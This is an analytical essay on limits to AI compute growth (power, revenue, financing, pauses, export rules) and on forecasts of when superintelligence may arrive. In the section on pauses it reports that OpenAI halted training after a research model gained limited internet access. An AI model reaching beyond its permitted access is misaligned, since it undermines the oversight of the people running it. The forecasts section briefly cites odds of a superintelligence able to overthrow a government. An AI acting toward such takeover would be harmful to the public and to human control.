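OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year. Computing grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

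In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave the needs of the world's AI chips as over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Suppose it was 30. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by a third, demand for power grows almost 1.9-fold a year:

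30 × 1.875^4 ≈ 370 gigawatts after four years

That is roughly three-quarters of what the United States uses on average today. Power stations and grid connections usually take years to build, so electricity is likely to slow the growth of computing before 2030 even if chip factories keep up. McKinsey, cited by The Information, projects that demand from all data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. AI alone would pass that in early 2029 on the trend above.

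The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX plans to expand its Colossus 2 site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's average of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the site would need about 1.6 gigawatts, a quarter of the power needed for the training run described as feasible by 2030 in the 2024 study.

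A company can also spread its work over several sites, which works better for running agents and small experiments than for one enormous training run. Anthropic is renting 1.43 gigawatts of new capacity at five sites, whose developers already had power connections and permits.

The price of electricity matters much less than its availability. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so paying twice the normal price for power would add little to its owner's total costs. Delays are harder to avoid by spending more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

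### Whether revenue can pay for ten times as much

Spending has grown faster than the 2024 study required. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their combined plans for the full year at between $720 billion and $740 billion.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of any AI developer. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.95 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which the company attributed partly to $5 billion in short-term computing deals. Spending on computing and infrastructure equalled nearly 60 per cent of revenue. By the end of October, sales were running at an annual rate of $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*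 (2026).

If a company always spends the same share of its revenue on computing, the amount it can afford grows with its revenue and with what a dollar buys. At 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, a tenfold increase takes:

| Yearly revenue growth | Yearly growth in affordable computing | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.9-fold | 1.7 years |
| 2.4-fold | 3.1-fold | 2.0 years |
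| 50% | 1.95-fold | 3.4 years |
| 20% | 1.56-fold | 5.2 years |
| None | 1.3-fold | 8.8 years |

Anthropic's sales were reportedly running at $65 billion a year at the end of July and rose to $81 billion over the next three months. That is equivalent to 2.4-fold growth a year, far slower than in early 2026, when sales more than tripled in one quarter. At that rate, revenue would reach about $480 billion in two years, and Anthropic could then pay for ten times as much computing. A second tenfold increase would require revenue of $2.8 trillion, over 2 per cent of today's world output, and a third would require more than $16 trillion. Revenue could plausibly fund one more tenfold increase and perhaps two, but a third would require AI to transform the economy first.

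Anthropic has committed to less than that so far. Of its $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year, 2.7 times its current spending on computing. OpenAI's plans are similar in scale. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its planned computing bill by $256 billion within months, to $856 billion, and expects to burn $278 billion in cash. If the $856 billion and the $278 billion cover the same years, customers would have to pay at least the remaining $578 billion.

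Companies can also borrow against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's new data centres. Lenders put up $34.5 billion for a separate company to buy TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from each TPU, guarantees most of this debt. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the unguaranteed part, which ranks last for repayment, pays 8.5 per cent. Lenders arranged much of the money when Anthropic's yearly revenue was around $9 billion, so Epoch AI doubts financing will be the immediate limit. In November, Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

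The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck. This is more plausible for the whole industry than for Anthropic. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further growth would depend on borrowing or selling shares. Supplier guarantees also offer little protection in a general downturn, because Broadcom would lose chip sales just when it had to cover Anthropic's debts.

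### The loop from revenue to computing

Better AI earns more money, which pays for more computing, which produces better AI. At Anthropic's recent pace, ten times today's computing would cost about six times as much as the current supply, because chips get cheaper in the meantime. This feedback loop can therefore pay for itself if the added computing raises revenue at least sixfold.

The loop has recently been much stronger than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, while their computing grew about fourfold a year. However, some of that revenue growth came from customers catching up with what models could already do, and the paper points out that this kind of growth fades after a few years unless each new level of ability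 attracts its own customers.

Demand has also raised the price of computing. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the cost of renting a chip used to fall about 30 per cent a year, but it rose 30 per cent in four months in early 2026. Todd estimates that an H100 costs about $2 an hour to rent and can run ten copies of a model like GPT-5. If AI became as useful as office staff, who cost around $50 an hour, rents could rise much further. Higher rents would attract investment in chip factories, but experiments would cost more until those factories opened.

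OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the rest of the industry because they used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If their share starts at 20 per cent and their computing quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will use about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would then have to more than double annually to sustain fourfold growth. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

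Economists disagree about whether AI would greatly speed up economic growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that growth could become about ten times faster if AI could replace human labour broadly. Today, a country that doubles its machines but not its workers gets much less than double the output. If machines could do all the work, doubling them would double output, and owners could spend the extra output on more machines. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year after upkeep. If owners reinvest half of that, the number of machines grows by 25 per cent a year, whereas the world economy now grows by about 3 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu find a tenfold acceleration plausible but do not think the evidence justifies high confidence in it.

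Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) describe the main obstacle in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If some essential tasks remain hard to automate, those tasks determine how fast the economy grows. Suppose AI can do a share a of all work and becomes p times as productive at it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between that work and the rest:

output compared with today = 1 / (1 − a + a/p)

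If AI can do a third of all work, making that work ten times as productive raises output by 43 per cent, and even an infinite gain raises it by only 50 per cent. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.7 per cent within ten years. He multiplies the 4.6 per cent of tasks that he thinks companies could profitably automate by cost savings of about 14 per cent. His estimate assumes much weaker AI than today's and leaves out AI's effect on research.

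The bottleneck argument is persuasive about the economy as a whole, but superintelligence might not require explosive growth. A 50 per cent rise in world output would be worth over $50 trillion a year, far more than the cost of two further tenfold increases in one company's computing. Slow progress in restaurants or nursing would not hold up the loop. The bottlenecks that matter here are the industries that make chips, memory and power equipment, and the speed at which customers adopt AI. Cunningham and colleagues also name power, capital and general economic growth as possible limits on computing.

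### Progress with fewer new chips

If investment levelled off, growth in computing power would slow gradually. If companies bought 83 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and the same number every year afterwards, the world's total would grow by 61 per cent in 2028, 38 per cent in 2029 and 27 per cent in 2030, before subtracting worn-out chips. If companies instead spent the same amount each year, growth would be somewhat faster because chips keep improving.

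These limits would slow scaling more than the other three routes to superintelligence. Better algorithms would still increase effective compute, but some have helped mainly in increasingly large training runs.

Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the strongest models. Even the lower figure would allow 3,300 groups as large as the one that solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem. If such groups are still not superintelligent, the main reason will be the quality of the agents or their coordination rather than a shortage of chips. More chips would help chiefly by letting developers train better agents.

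A small team with a fixed budget could develop new methods, but it would need many chips to show that they worked at scale. Recursive self-improvement could continue through software, but only as long as researchers could keep learning from a limited number of experiments. AI-designed chips would help little without funding to manufacture them.

### Pauses, export rules and bans

People can also slow AI down on purpose. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). In August it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, 2026). The September pause lasted eleven days, about a tenth of the time in which METR's time horizon has recently doubled, and researchers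 could do other work in the meantime. OpenAI's new reviews may take more time in the long run, because every model has to pass one before staff use it and another before release.

A longer pause would probably delay progress by less than its length if companies kept buying chips. After a year-long pause, a company whose computing power grew 2.5-fold a year would restart with 2.5 times as much and could make up some of the lost time.

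Export controls mainly slow Chinese developers. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies have therefore rented chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). The Business Times reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad (2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

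As long as American companies lead, such rules have little direct effect on when the first superintelligence could arrive. They could speed its arrival by leaving those companies more chips, or delay it if weaker competition from China made Americans more willing to slow down.

A ban could have a much larger effect. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, 2026). The bill has not become law. Because most AI computing is in the United States, an enforced ban there could delay superintelligence for years. The delay would be shorter if companies could build data centres in countries without a ban, or if Chinese developers, whose models are some months behind,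 continued their work.

Competition makes voluntary restraint hard to maintain, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and the revenue it needs to buy its next chips. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, as The Next Web (2026) notes in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A joint pause would solve that problem but could bring legal trouble. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. If a long pause drove away customers, Anthropic would also find it difficult to pay the $69.8 billion due for computing by the end of September 2027, which is more than its revenue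 in any year so far.

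## When different forecasters expect superintelligence, and why they differ

Most published dates for superintelligence assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. The AI Futures Project has made this assumption explicit since August 2026, when it decided in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) to forecast how soon each milestone could arrive if companies went as fast as the technology allows. An enforced ban would make such dates irrelevant without showing that they were wrong.

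### Forecasts in November 2026

Many forecasters moved their dates earlier in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that within a year there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Later that month, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who gave different odds for the same event.

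| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 6 November | Superintelligence | Within a year by naive extrapolation; no probability of her own | The acceleration compounds | Each speed-up of research brings about another |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | SAR and TED-AI | SAR likely in 2027; 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration |
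| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 10 November | Superintelligence | No date | – | People and organisations set the pace of AI's effects |
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | – | AI research will go the way of mathematics |
| Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Nothing slows down | Skills gained inside a data centre work outside it |
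| Mowshowitz, 18 November | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | – | Small changes in acceleration move the date a lot |
| Sentinel, 19 November | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | – | – |
| Tadepalli, 22 November | TED-AI | Unlikely in 2027 | – | Extra experimental compute explains much of the acceleration |
| Erdil, 27 November | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 | – | – |
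| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | AI that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts | No date | – | Nobody can predict when a new method will arrive |

The ten estimates are not all independent, because several of the forecasters were reacting to the same METR assessment, and an error in it would affect all of their estimates. Cotra's entry is also a weaker prediction than it looks, because she is describing where a trend leads if it continues, which doesn't mean she expects it to.

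Patel changed his mind more than most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He says he changed his mind mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

### Surveys, panels and their record

Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates. In the best-known survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One version asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Another version asked the same about every occupation, and the 50 per cent date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording. The AI Futures Project adds that answers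 changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

The survey is now mostly of historical interest, since its respondents had not seen a reasoning model or a useful coding agent. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began polling a panel of over 300 AI experts. They were asked about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. On average they gave it a 23 per cent chance, though they answered before AI's mathematical proofs of 2026. Users of forecasting websites expected faster progress. In December 2025 a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030.

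Experts' recent record is a reason to move their dates earlier. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, as was Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

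Anthropic's forecast is a test of Todd's rule. In March 2025, the company told the US government to expect "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that this was unlikely. Todd did not check whether his rule holds for two-year forecasts, but if it does, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031.

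Forecasts based on computing power rather than opinion have done surprisingly well. The AI Futures Project traces this method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations a brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, but later changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each settled on the late 2020s. In 2020 Cotra instead estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-like system, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median of 2050. Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on research to her method, and his model gave 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

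### Extending the trends

The AI Futures Project uses several forecasting methods that don't require an elaborate model. The simplest extrapolates AI companies' revenue until it matches the size of the world economy. If revenue grew 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion in late 2025, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight, but nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI, and fast-growing industries have always levelled off.

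In August, Lifland and colleagues made coding uplift their preferred guide to the Automated Coder. They subtract one from the uplift, which leaves only AI's contribution, and assume that this grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching that takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the middle value in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The starting uplift matters more, since the date would be 2030 if AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest plausible value.

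The uplift required for an Automated Coder is easier to guess than the required time horizon, but estimates of today's uplift still depend heavily on engineers' self-reports.

In November the group applied similar reasoning to SAR:

| Trend or model | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
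| AI keeps taking over tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. The date for uplift per ECI point is December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so that the whole speed-up has happened since. Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can sustain an explosion.

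The first four methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which tends to make their dates too late. However, they rely largely on evidence from one company over a short period. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, or a single change in training produced part of the recent improvement, several of the methods will give dates that are too early.

### Simulated futures

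The group's full model includes the feedback loop that the simple methods omit. It starts with growth in chips, research staff and algorithms, which together determine effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI automates more coding and its research taste improves. Both speed up algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute again.

Nobody knows the strength of most of these links, so each forecaster gives a range for every setting. Some ranges come from data, but the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The computer draws one value from each range, simulates the resulting future, and repeats this many times. The median forecast for a milestone is the date by which half the simulations have reached it. The forecasters then adjust the result for whatever they think the model omits.

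In August, Halstead's settings gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. The group also began to simulate the training of each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

For their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues used the August model but kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration they had derived from METR's figures. The median date for SAR in those simulations was February 2027. In the median case, AI's research taste would still be ordinary in September 2026 and become the best in the world about five months later.

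In the group's own August forecast, such a fast acceleration was very unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The February date therefore comes from a small set of simulated futures with unusual settings.

Such a surprise can mean that the unusual settings were right, but it can also mean that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90 per cent sure of the model's basic structure, and thought that an acceleration this large had a 20 per cent chance if the structure was wrong. After observing the acceleration, the forecaster should raise the chance of a faulty structure from 10 per cent to:

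(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 36 per cent

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the settings and to the structure but reached no firm conclusion. A third possibility is that AI's true effect was smaller than 1.7, which METR's wide margin of uncertainty allows. When a rough measurement disagrees with a reasonable prior forecast, the best estimate usually lies between them.

Adding a second observation makes the forecast later. The group also tried keeping only simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. Simulations chosen for November alone had typically grown faster, often from a lower starting point. For illustration, suppose AI's contribution keeps growing by the same factor every six months:

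| Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Growth in AI's contribution | Speed-up in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 7-fold | 5.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.5-fold | 3.5 |

A difference of 0.1 in the earlier estimate, far too small to measure reliably, changes the result a year later from 3.5 to 5.9. The February date is therefore the group's least dependable result, and the simpler extrapolations to the second half of 2027 are a better guide to what the group believes.

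### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible future in which AI reaches superintelligence in 2027. Many readers took this as the group's central forecast. In a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive many decades from now, which gives the forecasts a long tail of late dates.

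| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 most likely for AGI; Lifland's median for a Superhuman Coder was 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or 2032 (Lifland) | Less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gave SAR an even chance before 2029 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
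| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In December 2025 the group's new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The delay came more from better modelling than from new evidence, and the main change was a smaller speed-up from AI before it could do all the coding. Lifland's own view had moved less, because he had distrusted the old model's date of December 2028 and used 2030 instead.

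The change in April 2026 came mainly from evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised tasks and results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80 per cent horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, that alone brings the date forward by:

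4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6 months

The group also checks its forecasts against the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the scenario, takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after about 33 months. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51 months, in mid-2029. By July 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to 75 per cent, which would move the end of takeoff to about December 2028.

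### Later, then earlier

Forecasters should revise their estimates when evidence arrives, and if the earlier estimate was sound, nobody can predict the direction of the revision. All three of the group's revisions since December went in the same direction. This fits Todd's finding about forecasters in general, but three revisions are too few to prove that the group reacts too slowly. Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing similar signs for months.

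In December the group moved its dates later because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's assessment suggests that AI is providing a lot of that help, so the group now appears to have changed its most important assumption in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo noticed at the time that the model conflicted with his intuition that an Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

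Agreement between methods was also a poor guide. In August Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave about the same date for the Automated Coder, and he became slightly more confident. The group conceded that it might have chosen settings that confirmed its existing views. Three months later, an assessment of a single company outweighed that agreement.

The measure behind the November revision, AI's uplift of software research, has been unstable. In August, it was much further behind the *AI 2027* scenario than other measures were, partly because Lifland and colleagues had lowered their estimate of the initial uplift. By November, they put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of the scenario. Models had improved, but much of the change came from better access to information about Anthropic. Another assessment, perhaps of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, could move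 the forecast just as far in either direction.

Lifland's range of dates has held up better than his median. In December he gave a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2085. A SAR in 2027 would be near the early end of that range. The revisions are good evidence that a median date can move by several years within months, so anyone planning around one should expect it to move again.

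### Three kinds of disagreement

Some forecasters disagree mainly because they are predicting different things. Patel uses "superintelligence" for AI that matches the best experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI. Tadepalli uses it the same way when he argues against a 2027 date. The AI Futures Project and DeepMind both set a higher bar for ASI. Mowshowitz points out that people also predict the timing of different kinds of event, such as the first system with a certain ability, its first large effect on the world, or the moment when people can no longer change course.

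*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Someone can accept one and reject the next. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, for example, take the first seriously but do not endorse the second.

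Forecasters also disagree about what the same data mean. Lifland and colleagues and Tadepalli both start from METR's assessment. If AI is responsible for a 1.7-fold acceleration, the simulations predict SAR within months. If AI contributed only a little more than the 10 to 12 per cent that Tadepalli derives from OpenAI's survey, then Kokotajlo's August settings, which gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, need little change. Better data on Anthropic's experimental compute could resolve much of this disagreement.

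Views about bottlenecks matter most for the later milestones. Suppose two forecasters both give SAR a 70 per cent chance of arriving in 2027. One thinks that, if it does, TED-AI has a 70 per cent chance of following before the end of that year. The other expects long delays while AI gathers data from other fields, and puts that chance at 10 per cent. Their forecasts for TED-AI before 2028 are then 49 per cent and 7 per cent. The first is near the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give, and the second is compatible with Tadepalli's "unlikely", even though the two forecasters agree about SAR.

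### How much each disagreement explains

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, a different milestone, so the 13-year gap is not a direct measure of their disagreement. Patel compared their odds of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent and Erdil about 20. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan.

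Erdil's 20 per cent gives a rough idea of how much of the gap is due to definitions. It covers about 25 months. If the chance stayed the same in every later period of that length, the time to reach 50 per cent would be:

25 months × ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 78 months

That puts Erdil's median for expert-beating AI in about mid-2033. Around seven of the 13 years would then come from comparing different milestones, and six from real disagreement. This split depends on the constant rate, which is a guess. If Erdil thinks the chance rises as AI improves, his median is earlier and the difference in milestones explains more of the gap. Part of the seven years also reflects disagreement about bottlenecks, because full automation may require robots and factories, and Kokotajlo probably expects those to follow sooner than Erdil does.

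Their published odds do not show how the other six years divide between data and bottlenecks. Kokotajlo's disagreement with Lifland in December 2025 is easier to break down, because both used the same model and the same definition of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. With Lifland's settings the model gave late 2030, so their different readings of the evidence explain about one year of the gap. Lifland then moved his date to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of data might slow AI down.

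| Source of the gap | Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Different milestones | About 7 years | None |
| Different readings of the evidence | About 6 years together with bottlenecks | About 1 year |
| Bottlenecks and possible mistakes in the model | Included above | About 1½ years |

The last two rows partly overlap, since some of the model's settings, such as how much experimental compute limits research, are views about bottlenecks. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder were still two years apart. By November both expected a SAR in 2027, and the group's remaining disagreement was over TED-AI, with members' estimates ranging from 35 to 65 per cent.
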